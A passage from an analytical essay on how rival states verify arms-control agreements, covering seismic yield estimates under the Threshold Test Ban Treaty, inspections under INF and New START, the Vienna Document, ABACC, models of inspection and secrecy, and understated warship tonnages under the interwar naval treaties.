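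*Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested narrower ranges. If the range is *w* chips wide, an extra chip is worth 15/*w* + 0.05 euros to the player who gives it, which exceeds €1 only if *w* is below about 16. Players should therefore cooperate if the threshold lies between 145 and 155, but not if it lies between 140 and 160. Behaviour did differ sharply on either side of such a dividing line, as groups with a narrow range often avoided the catastrophe and those with a wide one almost never did. This suggests that research which narrows the uncertainty a little may change nothing until the range is narrow enough for restraint to be in each party's own interest.

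Rivals cannot solve the problem just by agreeing on a clear threshold. They can set one at 20 tonnes without knowing whether the dangerous amount is 60 tonnes or 200. But crossing a threshold in nature causes harm directly, whereas nothing happens to a state that passes 20 tonnes unless the other parties act. Barrett and Dannenberg's players could also agree on a target, but those who faced an uncertain threshold still gave less than the target required.

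A clear line lets the others tell who has broken a promise, provided they can measure the stock well enough. With the 100-to-200 range, a player gained €0.80 by withholding a valuable chip, so a guaranteed penalty of slightly more than €0.80 for each missing chip would have made it worthwhile to keep the pledge. The players would only have needed to know that the others would notice a missing chip and penalize its owner, even if they didn't know where the catastrophe began.

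## What happens when rivals cannot measure a threshold exactly?

The size of an underground explosion is hard to measure from thousands of kilometres away. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit the size of their nuclear tests, and for years each had to judge the other's compliance mainly from vibrations in the ground. American officials came to suspect the Soviet Union of cheating, largely because they had underestimated how well Soviet rock carries those vibrations.

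### The Threshold Test Ban Treaty

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty banned underground nuclear weapon tests with a yield, or energy release, above 150 kilotons. A kiloton is roughly the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 13 kilotons. Despite the treaty's name, 150 kilotons was a limit and not a reporting threshold.

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev chose the number themselves. Timerbaev (2007), a Soviet diplomat, recalls in *On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* that the delegations had instructions to draft the text with a blank for the figure, which the two leaders would fill in at their Moscow summit. They signed the treaty on 3 July 1974. Both countries had carried out many tests above the limit in the 1960s. The Federation of American Scientists' *Threshold Test Ban Treaty* considers the limit militarily important because it kept them from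 testing new warheads in the megaton range.

The original protocol to the treaty required each side to share geological data and details of two explosions from each distinct testing area, so that the other could calibrate its instruments. But this requirement would take effect only when both governments ratified the treaty. The US Senate withheld its consent, partly because it doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests accurately enough, so the two sides never exchanged the data that would have improved the measurements. In the meantime, both governments said they would observe the limit.

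### Estimating yield from seismic waves

An underground explosion sends out P waves, which travel through the Earth by compressing the rock, much as sound travels through air. Seismologists measure the size of the wave at many stations, correct for distance, take logarithms and average the results to get a magnitude. They then use a formula that links magnitude to yield:

*m* = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *Y*

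Here *m* is the magnitude and *Y* is the yield in kilotons. The constant *a* is the magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion at the site, and *b* is how much the magnitude rises when the yield grows tenfold. Seismologists estimate both constants from explosions of known yield. For the United States, these were mostly its own tests in Nevada.

*Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a report by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, explains that the rock deep beneath Nevada is unusually hot, and perhaps partly molten, so it absorbs much of the energy of a passing seismic wave. The rock beneath the Soviet Union's main test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, is old, cold and solid, and transmits more of the energy. An explosion at Semipalatinsk therefore looks larger on a seismograph than an explosion of the same size in Nevada.

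The US government kept its own constants secret, but Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give published values of 4.45 and 0.75 for Semipalatinsk, and 3.92 and 0.81 for Nevada. A legal test of exactly 150 kilotons at Semipalatinsk would have a magnitude of

*m* = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀ 150 = 6.08

An analyst who used the Nevada constants would then calculate

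log₁₀ *Y* = (6.08 − 3.92) / 0.81 = 2.67

This gives a yield of about 467 kilotons, more than three times the limit. Slightly different constants in the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) give about 420 kilotons. With either set of constants, the legal test would look like a serious violation.

Analysts can account for the difference by subtracting a "bias correction" from the Soviet magnitude before they use the Nevada formula. But the correction must be almost exact, because the scale is logarithmic. With the Semipalatinsk constants, an error of 0.1 in magnitude changes the estimated yield by about 36%.

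### The charge of cheating

The largest tests at Semipalatinsk had magnitudes of about 5.8 just after the limit took effect in 1976, and rose to about 6.2 over the next few years, so the Soviet Union seemed to have begun ignoring the limit. The table uses the Nevada formula from *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) to show how much the estimated yield of a magnitude 6.2 test depends on the correction.

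| Amount subtracted from the Soviet magnitude | Estimated yield |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 630 kilotons |
| 0.2 | 355 kilotons |
| 0.35 | 230 kilotons |
| 0.45 | 173 kilotons |

According to Evernden and Marsh, studies in the early 1970s had already shown the bias, but the US government rejected them until 1977 and then chose a correction of only 0.2. Officials later raised the correction more than once, but the suspicion remained. In March 1987 the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty.

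Many seismologists disagreed, and they could check the correction without knowing any Soviet yields. Explosions also produce surface waves, which largely avoid the hot rock deep below Nevada. Evernden and Marsh compared P waves and surface waves for 33 Soviet tests. With no correction, the P waves gave yields three to four times as large. The two estimates agreed if the correction was about 0.45 for Semipalatinsk and 0.35 for the other Soviet site, on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya.

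Jack Evernden had helped to discover the bias, so he was defending his own work. But the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, also found the pattern of Soviet tests consistent with the 150-kiloton limit. The Soviet Union might also have moved its larger tests from Novaya Zemlya to Semipalatinsk, which would explain the rise in magnitudes without a violation.

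The evidence did not rule out tests slightly over the limit. Even with a correction of 0.45, Evernden and Marsh calculated that the largest tests averaged about 175 kilotons. They suspected an error in the seismic details, and argued that the Soviet Union would gain no technical advantage from the extra 25 kilotons. Another group, whose figures the Office of Technology Assessment published, estimated that the six largest tests averaged about 150 kilotons.

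### False accusations and missed violations

Even if everyone agreed on the correction, estimates would still vary from test to test because instruments, background noise and small differences in the rock affect the readings. In the 1980s US officials described their estimates of Soviet yields as accurate to a factor of two, meaning that the true yield lies between half and twice the estimate in 95 cases out of 100.

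A government that monitors a limit must therefore decide how high an estimate should be before it accuses a rival. The table shows the consequences of this choice for a legal test of 150 kilotons and an illegal one of 300. Its figures hold if the errors are random and follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale. American seismologists could achieve the factor of 1.3 in Nevada, where they knew the site well.

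| Estimate that leads to an accusation | Legal test accused (factor of 2) | Illegal test missed (factor of 2) | Legal test accused (factor of 1.3) | Illegal test missed (factor of 1.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 150 kilotons | 50% | 2.5% | 50% | Under 0.1% |
| Above 190 kilotons | 25% | 10% | 4% | Under 0.1% |
| Above 225 kilotons | 13% | 21% | 0.1% | 2% |
| Above 300 kilotons | 2.5% | 50% | Under 0.1% | 50% |

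Moving the line makes either false accusations or missed violations less likely, but makes the other more likely. Better measurement can reduce both. If the line is at 225 kilotons, reducing measurement uncertainty from a factor of 2 to a factor of 1.3 cuts the chance of a false accusation from 13% to 0.1%, and of a missed violation from 21% to 2%.

The Office of Technology Assessment compared an estimate of 160 kilotons to a radar reading of 58.7 miles an hour where the limit is 55. Police would not normally issue a ticket, because speedometers and radar are both imprecise. By the same standard, an estimate would have to reach about 180 or 190 kilotons to suggest a probable violation. Because weapon designers cannot predict a yield exactly, the two governments had already agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, although either side could ask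 for consultations about them.

Random errors are less likely to hide cheating when a country exceeds the limit repeatedly. A single 300-kiloton test has about one chance in 40 of appearing to be 150 kilotons or less, but three such tests have only about one chance in 64,000 of all doing so. Repeated testing can also make an honest country look guilty. If it carries out 20 tests at exactly 150 kilotons, there is a 92% chance that at least one will appear to be 225 kilotons or more.

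Judging the whole series of tests is therefore better than judging only the most suspicious one. Depending on the method, the best estimates put about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests above the limit. When analysts applied the same method to American tests, about as many seemed to exceed it.

A mistaken bias correction is more dangerous than random error because it affects every test in the same direction. If the United States had subtracted too much from Soviet magnitudes, and the Soviet Union had known this, it could have carried out oversized tests that consistently looked legal. Subtracting too little made legal tests look like a pattern of cheating. More seismic stations would not have corrected such a mistake if analysts had put their readings into the same wrong formula.

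People also disagreed about how much accuracy was enough. In 1974 American officials accepted a factor of two, at a lower level of confidence than they later used. By 1987 the administration wanted a factor of 1.3, which was the claimed accuracy of a new American measuring system. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that many people thought officials had chosen the standard to suit the system. It argued that governments should first decide how much protection they need against cheating, and then ask whether the available instruments can provide it.

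### Joint calibration

The American system, CORRTEX, measures an explosion's yield with an electrical cable, which engineers lower into a hole drilled about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes and short-circuits the cable, and engineers measure how quickly the undamaged part shortens to find how fast the shock wave is expanding. Larger explosions produce faster shock waves, so engineers can calculate the yield from this speed. They must survey the hole carefully, because an error of one metre in the distance changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons for a test near the limit.

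The Reagan administration wanted to use CORRTEX for every test above 50 kilotons. This would have required sending foreign staff and equipment to the test site each time, and CORRTEX could not detect a secret test elsewhere. The Office of Technology Assessment preferred to use it on a few explosions to find their true yields, then correct the seismic formula to match. It estimated that seismologists could then match the accuracy of CORRTEX from a distance.

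The Soviet Union proposed a joint calibration of this kind in July 1987. The offer was some evidence that the Soviets had not been cheating on a large scale, because a better formula would also give better estimates of their past tests. Private scientists had begun similar work in 1986, when the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near both countries' test sites. Soviet engineers set off chemical explosions of known size for the stations to record.

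In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each government measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site from close range. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017) credits the experiment's success with opening the way to ratification. The governments agreed on a new protocol in June 1990, and the treaty came into force on 11 December, more than 16 years after Nixon and Brezhnev signed it.

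Later evidence supported the seismologists' methods. *Yield determination of Soviet underground nuclear explosions*, by Ringdal and Marshall (1989), estimated the yields of 96 Soviet explosions from three independent seismic measures. After the Cold War, Russia released information about past test yields, and *Seismic Magnitudes of Underground Nuclear Explosion Signals and Their Uses* (2020) reports that a recalibrated formula for Semipalatinsk fits this information very well. The fit makes the very high estimates of the 1980s hard to defend, though it does not prove that every test stayed below 150 kilotons.

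### The buffer in the 1990 protocol

The new protocol kept the 150-kiloton limit but added lower thresholds for extra checks. *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT)* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2017) explains that if one side planned a test above 35 kilotons, the other had a right to on-site inspection. Above 50 kilotons, the other side could also measure the yield with seismographs and close-range methods such as CORRTEX.

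If these rights had begun only at 150 kilotons, a government could have declared a test of 149 kilotons, kept foreign instruments away and set off a bomb of 180. Distant seismographs could not reliably have detected the difference. Because the rights began at 50 kilotons, a government that wanted to break the limit without close measurement would have had to pass off an explosion of more than 150 kilotons as one of 50 or less. Even if seismic estimates were accurate only to a factor of two, a 150-kiloton test would appear that small about once in 1,000 times. This figure assumes that errors follow a bell curve, which is a poor guide to such rare errors, so the true figure could be higher, but the deception would still be very risky.

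The buffer therefore let the parties discover a serious lie without precise seismic estimates. For a test near the limit, where precision did matter, they could measure from close by. The drawback was that each side had to admit foreigners to tests well below the level that worried anyone.

Nobody knows how well the protocol would have worked over many years. The Soviet Union held its last nuclear test in October 1990, two months before the treaty came into force, so the new rules never applied to a Soviet explosion. The experiment and the protocol helped end the argument over ratification, but they had little chance to catch or deter cheating.

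Calibration also works only under conditions like those in which it was done. A correction for one test site may be wrong for another with different rock, so the Office of Technology Assessment recommended confining nuclear tests to calibrated sites. Similarly, AI companies' scores may not be comparable if the companies test their models on different data.

A lower limit would also have been harder to monitor because a country can muffle a small explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This can make some of its seismic waves up to 70 times smaller, but it is not a practical way to hide a test above about 10 kilotons because the cavity would have to be too large. The Office of Technology Assessment suggested starting with a limit of 10 kilotons while building a network of stations able to monitor tests of one or two kilotons. The governments could lower the limit once they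 had learned from experience how small an explosion they could measure.

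## How have rival states checked one another's reports?

States monitor one another's compliance with their own satellites, sensors and other instruments, known as national technical means. The seismographs that recorded Soviet nuclear tests are one example. For the first fifteen years of agreements on long-range missiles, the superpowers relied almost entirely on these instruments. They later added detailed declarations, routine messages and inspectors, but have lost most of these additions since 2023.

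### SALT: satellites and private talks

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT): a treaty that restricted defences against ballistic missiles, and an interim agreement that barred both sides from starting to build new fixed launchers for intercontinental missiles. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* describes intensive research into limits that each side could verify without entering the other's territory.

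The agreements relied on satellites and also protected them. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means or deliberately hide things from them. But the interim agreement, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, allowed both sides to continue their existing construction and assembly practices, even if these concealed things from the satellites.

A satellite picture can show a new building without showing what it is for. The two governments therefore set up a Standing Consultative Commission, where each could ask the other about anything that looked suspicious. Each sent a commissioner, a deputy and advisers. They met in Geneva at least twice a year, and either commissioner could call an extra session. The table lists some of the questions the United States raised, taken from a State Department account in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's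 *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979).

| What the United States noticed | What happened |
|---|---|
| New silos of an unfamiliar design (1973) | The Soviet Union said they were launch-control posts, and the United States eventually agreed |
| An air-defence radar that seemed to track missiles in flight (1973–74) | The Soviet Union denied any breach, and the activity stopped soon after the complaint |
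| More concealment around missile programmes (1974) | The increase had ended by early 1975 |
| A "light" missile much larger than earlier ones (1975) | This broke no rule, because the two sides had never agreed on a definition, but the next treaty supplied one |
| Test launchers that the Soviet Union had reported as properly dismantled | American evidence showed that several did not meet the agreed procedures |

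The launchers no longer worked and had no military importance. The United States complained anyway, to make clear that it expected accurate reports. It is easy to establish this expectation over something trivial, before a false report concerns something that matters.

The commission worked in secret. Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner, told the senators that privacy went against the American preference for openness but had made the exchanges more candid. His government informed several committees of Congress about the results. The public could judge the record only from official summaries. The State Department wrote this one in July 1979, when the administration wanted the Senate to approve a second SALT treaty and so had a reason to describe the commission as a success. The account also does not cover any violations that the satellites missed.

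The second treaty, SALT II, would have added regular declarations, but the Senate never approved it. The two governments had agreed on figures for ten categories of weapons, such as launchers for submarine missiles, and would have updated them at each session of the commission.

### The INF Treaty: inspectors at the factory gate

The United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's silos by satellite, but they could easily lose track of a small missile on a truck. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Many of these were mobile, so each side had to let in the other's inspectors.

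The United States and the Soviet Union began by exchanging lists of their missiles, launchers and sites. The United States declared 31 facilities and the Soviet Union 133. Over the next 90 days, inspectors visited these facilities to check the lists. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they recorded 7,681 items and checked the standard length, diameter, height and weight of each type so that later inspectors could identify it. Other teams watched the destruction of the weapons, which took three years and eliminated 2,692 missiles.

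Each side could also visit declared sites at short notice. The US State Department's fact sheet of May 2001 gives the quota as 20 visits a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 in all. Disarmament Diplomacy's *INF Treaty Inspection Regime Successfully Concluded* (2001) reported that the United States carried out 851 inspections of all kinds, and the Soviet Union and its successors carried out 540.

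The most unusual arrangement was at a missile plant in Votkinsk, in the Urals. *A Status Report on INF Inspections* explains that the plant had made the banned SS-20 and was then making the SS-25, a legal intercontinental missile that looked much like it from the outside. Up to 30 American inspectors lived outside the plant's gates and checked what came out. A Soviet team did the same at a former missile plant in Magna, Utah, and neither team had to see the production line.

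The ban was permanent, but the inspections ended on 31 May 2001. When the United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile, it could rely only on its own intelligence because it no longer had the right to send inspectors. Russia denied the charge, and the treaty collapsed in 2019.

### START and New START: declarations, notices and spot checks

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 extended declarations and inspections to intercontinental weapons. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that START limited warheads indirectly, by assigning a number of warheads to each launcher, so that a count of launchers gave an upper limit on warheads. For example, a missile carrying three warheads could count as carrying ten.

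New START, which replaced it in February 2011, counted the warheads that were actually on the missiles. It had three limits for each side:

- 1,550 deployed warheads
- 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers
- 800 missile launchers and heavy bombers, whether deployed or not.

Under the first limit, each bomber counted as one warhead however many it could carry, so the real total could exceed 1,550 by a few hundred, according to Wikipedia's *New START*.

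Each government had to declare its forces within 45 days of the treaty's start and update the figures every six months. Between updates, it sent short notifications of changes. The United States, for example, sent one whenever a heavy bomber left the country for more than 24 hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New START*. Each side could compare this running account of the other's forces with its own satellite pictures. If the pictures showed a bomber at a foreign base and no notification had arrived, it could ask the other side to explain.

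Inspectors checked what satellites could not see. Each side could make 18 inspections a year, up to ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each missile there carried. The inspectors then picked a missile, and the hosts covered its warheads before opening its nose. The inspectors could count the covered objects without learning how the warheads were built.

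This was a spot check, and repeating it made cheating more likely to be caught. Suppose a country secretly put extra warheads on one missile in ten, and inspectors chose ten missiles a year at random. They would have a 65% chance of finding at least one overloaded missile in the first year and a 96% chance within three years. If only one missile in fifty were overloaded, the first-year chance would be 18%, but the violation would also matter much less.

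Under New START, the United States and Russia carried out 328 inspections, close to the maximum allowed each year until the pandemic halted visits in March 2020. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working* reports 19,852 notifications by about that time, and the total passed 25,000 before Russia stopped sending them. In its declaration for March 2022, Russia reported 1,474 deployed warheads and 526 deployed missiles and bombers, both below the treaty's limits.

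### How New START ended

The inspections never resumed. In August 2022, six months after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia barred American inspectors and complained that its own inspectors lacked equal access. It then called off a meeting of the treaty's consultative commission. In February 2023 it suspended the treaty, though it said it would respect the numerical limits, and by March it had stopped sending the required notifications, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START*. The United States called the suspension unlawful and withheld its own data in return.

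The United States could still count silos, submarines and bombers by satellite, but it could not see how many warheads each missile carried. In January 2023 the State Department said it could no longer verify the number of Russian warheads precisely. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the department nevertheless judged that Russia had probably been under the limit at the end of 2022, and that any earlier excess would not have been militarily significant. Years of inspections had given the Americans a good baseline, but it became less useful with each year that passed without new inspections.

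New START expired on 5 February 2026. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep its limits for another year if the United States did the same, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported "handshake deal" to do nothing drastic for six months. That period passed without a replacement for the treaty.

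On 19 November 2026 the leaders of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, Reuters reported in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has little reason to accept equal limits soon. It has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, according to estimates in the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026).

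Some older reporting duties did not depend on New START. Under a 1988 agreement, the United States and Russia must give each other at least 24 hours' notice before launching an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. The notice includes the planned date, launch area and impact area. Russia said in 2023 that it would continue to give these notices despite suspending New START. A 1989 agreement calls for two weeks' notice of one major exercise a year involving heavy bombers.

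The 1988 agreement sets only a reporting threshold. A country must give notice of even a single launch, but it may test as many missiles as it likes. Both sides benefit even when relations are terrible, because neither wants the other to mistake a test for an attack. The notice also reveals little, since the other side's early-warning satellites would detect the launch anyway. This may help explain why the agreement has outlasted others that demanded more.

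### The Vienna Document and the 12,700 troops

European states have a similar system for military exercises. The Vienna Document, first adopted in 1990 and last revised in 2011, is a political commitment among members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, including Russia and the United States. A state that plans an exercise with at least 9,000 troops must notify the others 42 days ahead. If the exercise involves at least 13,000, it must also invite them to send observers. The same duties can apply to exercises with fewer troops if they include enough tanks or guns, or a large enough landing from the sea or air.

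In September 2017 Russia and Belarus held a joint exercise called Zapad and declared 12,700 troops, 300 short of the level at which observers would have had a right to attend. Western governments did not believe the figure. The German defence minister expected more than 100,000, and other estimates started at about 40,000.

Much of the disagreement was about which activities counted as part of the exercise. The thresholds apply to troops under a single operational command, and Russia held several other drills at about the same time. It treated them as separate exercises, while its critics added them together. This resembles splitting a cash deposit to stay under a reporting threshold, and a similar remedy would be to combine activities that are close together in time and purpose. Russia had little incentive to accept such a rule. It also often used an exemption for snap exercises, which don't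 have to be notified in advance if the troops taking part aren't told in advance.

Belarus invited observers from several neighbouring countries, and Russia let foreign military attachés watch part of the exercise. But selected visits could not settle a dispute about the total. The document also allows inspections, but no state has to accept more than three a year, which is very few for a country as large as Russia.

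The Vienna Document's biggest failure came in February 2022 and did not result from a miscount, since everyone could see the Russian troops massing near Ukraine's border. Ukraine used the document's procedure for unusual military activity to ask Russia to explain them. Russia gave no explanation within the required 48 hours, and the troops invaded on 24 February.

### Argentina and Brazil: inspectors from the rival's own laboratories

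Argentina and Brazil have gone further than any other rivals in inspecting each other. In the 1970s and 1980s both had military governments, stayed outside the NPT and built uranium-enrichment plants that no outsiders inspected. The plants could in principle have made uranium for a bomb, and each country worried about the other's.

Argentina and Brazil built trust through visits before they had a formal system. After both countries had returned to civilian rule, Brazil's president toured Argentina's enrichment plant in 1987, and Argentina's president visited a Brazilian one the following year. In 1991 the two governments promised to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC).

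Brazil and Argentina each declare their nuclear material to ABACC, their joint inspection agency. It has a small permanent staff in Rio de Janeiro and borrows inspectors from the two countries' nuclear organizations. Inspectors from each country check the other's plants. They understand the technology because they work with it at home, and each country learns directly what the other is doing. The IAEA also inspects the plants under an agreement among the two states and both agencies, so the two countries would find it hard to hide a deal to overlook something.

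ABACC is good evidence that rivals can run an intrusive system of mutual checks for decades. It is weaker evidence that inspections can create trust between enemies, because Argentina and Brazil had already settled a serious dispute over a dam in 1979 and their new civilian leaders wanted closer ties.

### Enough openness to reveal cheating, but not enough to invite attack

Mutual checks on this scale are unusual. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is because inspections reveal more than whether a state is complying. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also learns where its guards stand and which of its other weapons work. Agreement is therefore impossible if exposing cheating requires more openness than the inspected state can safely allow.

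Their model has one state that may arm in secret and another that watches. Let *s* be the chance that one period of secret work produces the weapon, and *k* the cost of the work. Let *q* be the chance that the watching state detects the work if it hasn't yet succeeded. *G* is what the weapon would gain the cheater compared with its position after a collapse, *S* is what the two states together gain from the agreement, and *d* is the weight they give to the next period. Cheating does not pay if

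*d*[*s* + *q*(1 − *s*)]*S* ≥ *dsG* − *k*

The left side is the most the cheater can expect to lose. It loses the benefits of the agreement if the others detect the work or if the work succeeds, since success reveals the weapon to them. The right side is the expected gain minus the cost. Suppose *d* is 0.9, *S* is 10, *G* is 40 and *k* is 0.9. If *s* is 0.1, the watching state needs a 22% chance of detecting the work in each period. If the weapon is quicker to build, so that *s* is 0.2, and nothing else changes, it needs about 63%.

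Above some level of openness, the watching state would gain more by using what it had learned to attack or build up its own arms than by keeping the agreement. If that level is 50% in this example, an agreement can control the slow weapon but not the fast one.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, an agreement is always possible if inspections reveal nothing else of military value, however tempting it is to cheat. Perfect monitoring reveals cheating as soon as it starts, so the cheater only ends up in the arms race it would have faced without an agreement. In the prisoner's dilemma between Arvia and Belmark, the cheater gained its points before anyone could respond, so no amount of monitoring could sustain the agreement once a single period of cheating was worth 40 points instead of 5. A more valuable weapon also raises what the cheater could expect without an agreement, so in Coe and Vaynman's full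 model *G* can't keep growing while everything else stays the same.

Between the wars of 1991 and 2003, Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors, and American officials took this as a sign of guilt, even though Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996. The sites it protected most strongly were Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the security service that both hid weapons work and guarded him. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had reportedly used inspection teams to contact plotters. Saddam therefore had a reason to keep inspectors out even with no weapons programmes to hide.

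The INF negotiations show how changing the method of inspection can protect secrets. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realized it did not want Soviet inspectors in its most secret factories. Negotiators instead agreed to monitor one production plant in each country, using a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the details of a permitted one. Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

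### Technologies that are easier or harder to check

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examine why openness conflicts with security more for some technologies than for others. They consider how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors need more access when the uses look alike, and that access exposes more secrets when the technology is widely used. They classify 24 technologies, some in more than one period, for a total of 29 cases.

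| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognize** | Long-range missiles since 1970, early satellites (2 cases). Several ways of checking are acceptable | Warships, aircraft, tanks (16 cases). States rely on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Military use hard to recognize** | Nuclear and chemical technology (6 cases). Agreements need intrusive inspections, and states can often accept them | Cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology, satellites since 1970 (5 cases). Almost no agreements |

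Satellites went from being among the easiest technologies to control by agreement to being among the hardest. In the 1960s they had few uses, and American intelligence could tell scientific satellites from possible weapons. By the late 1970s, armies and companies depended on satellites, and a spacecraft that could dock with one to repair it could also wreck it. The superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban anti-satellite weapons, and failed each time. In a 1984 report, the Reagan administration explained that nobody could verify a ban without inspections, and that inspections would reveal too much.

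The classification is somewhat loose and rests on Vaynman and Volpe's own judgements. They count the Biological Weapons Convention as support for their theory because it has no effective verification, even though it is an agreement in the group where they expect none. They put artificial intelligence in the same group and suggest that states agree on what they do with it instead of what they possess. They accept that other states could then respond only after the damage was done, which is a serious drawback if the damage might be catastrophic.

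The two articles disagree about what made SALT possible. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a freeze of missile numbers because the United States wanted inspections and the Soviet Union refused. By 1972 they no longer needed inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe reply that missiles had become easier to tell apart from space rockets. The two used to share the same boosters and launch pads, but by about 1970 missiles sat in silos while space rockets still used large, well-known launch sites. Both changes happened in the same few years, so this case can't show which mattered more. Analysts also needed the satellites to see the difference, though the satellites would have been of little use if there had been no difference to photograph.

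ABACC fits both theories well. Enrichment for a power station looks like enrichment for a bomb, so inspectors need to get close, but inspecting a uranium plant reveals little about the rest of a country's armed forces. Even so, Brazil put screens around its centrifuges at a plant in Resende, and in 2004 the IAEA agreed to inspect the plant without a full view of the centrifuges.

New START is harder to explain. Missiles and inspection methods were much the same in 2022 as in 2011, so Vaynman and Volpe's account, which deliberately leaves politics out, cannot explain why Russia shut the inspectors out. Coe and Vaynman's account might, because information about a bomber base is worth more to an enemy in wartime, and so the same inspections had become more dangerous for Russia. When Putin announced the suspension, he complained that the West wanted to inspect air bases that Ukraine had just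 attacked with drones. His complaint may also have been a pretext for putting pressure on Washington. The danger of inspections does not explain why Russia also stopped sending routine notifications, which it had managed to send for the first year of the war.

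## Why have some agreements been broken without detection?

A government can cheat by lying about a site that other governments know about, or by doing the forbidden work at a secret site. Inspectors can expose a lie about a known site by counting, weighing and taking samples, but they cannot visit a secret site until somebody tells them where to look. Even when inspectors find a violation, other governments may decide not to act on it.

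In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) compared five security agreements and concluded that strong inspection powers had been vital and that their absence had undermined the Biological Weapons Convention. This contrast is too simple, because countries such as Iraq and Syria hid weapons from international inspectorates that had professional staff and legal rights of access.

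### Overweight warships

In Washington in 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their navies. The treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons, and no cruiser could exceed 10,000. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, capped the total tonnage of the smaller warships in the three largest navies.

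These treaties relied on declarations without inspections. A government that began building a battleship had to tell the others its main dimensions and its standard displacement, which is the weight of the ship ready for sea but without fuel. Foreign naval officers could count ships and estimate their length from photographs, but they could not see how deep the hull went or how thick the armour was. They therefore largely had to trust the declared weight. The table gives approximate figures for some ships whose governments understated their weight.

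| Ships | Country | Declared weight (tons) | Actual weight (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mogami-class cruisers | Japan | 8,500 | 11,200 |
| Takao-class cruisers | Japan | 9,850 | 11,350 |
| Zara-class cruisers | Italy | 10,000 | 11,500 |
| Littorio-class battleships | Italy | 35,000 | 40,700 |
| *Bismarck* | Germany | 35,000 | 41,700 |

Designers' mistakes and later repairs caused some of the Japanese cruisers' excess displacement, but the Italian and German battleships exceeded their limits by far too much for that explanation. Germany was not a party to the Washington treaty but had accepted limits in separate agreements with Britain. British naval intelligence believed the displacement Germany reported for the *Bismarck*, partly because a broad ship with a shallow hull seemed suited to the Baltic Sea.

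Britain discovered one violation by accident. In 1936 the Italian Zara-class cruiser *Gorizia* went into dry dock at Gibraltar after an explosion, and British dockyard staff could see that it was well over 10,000 tons. Britain was then trying to keep Italy from moving closer to Germany, and it made no public protest.

Japan gained much more by leaving the treaties than by cheating on them. If each of its twelve heavy cruisers was about 1,000 tons overweight, the total excess was 12,000 tons, or roughly one extra cruiser. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. By 1937 it was no longer bound by any naval agreement, and that year it began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons.

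Japan kept the size of the *Yamato* secret, but its refusal to report was itself a warning, which the United States, Britain and France could see without an inspectorate. When Japan refused in 1938 to say whether it was building ships above 35,000 tons, they raised their own limit to 45,000.

Inspectors with access to dockyards would probably have exposed the overweight ships, since a ship's weight is easy to work out from measurements of its hull. They might have kept some Italian and German battleships several thousand tons lighter. But they could not have stopped Japan from leaving, and the case of the *Gorizia* shows that a government with good evidence of a violation may still keep quiet.

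### The secret Soviet biological weapons programme

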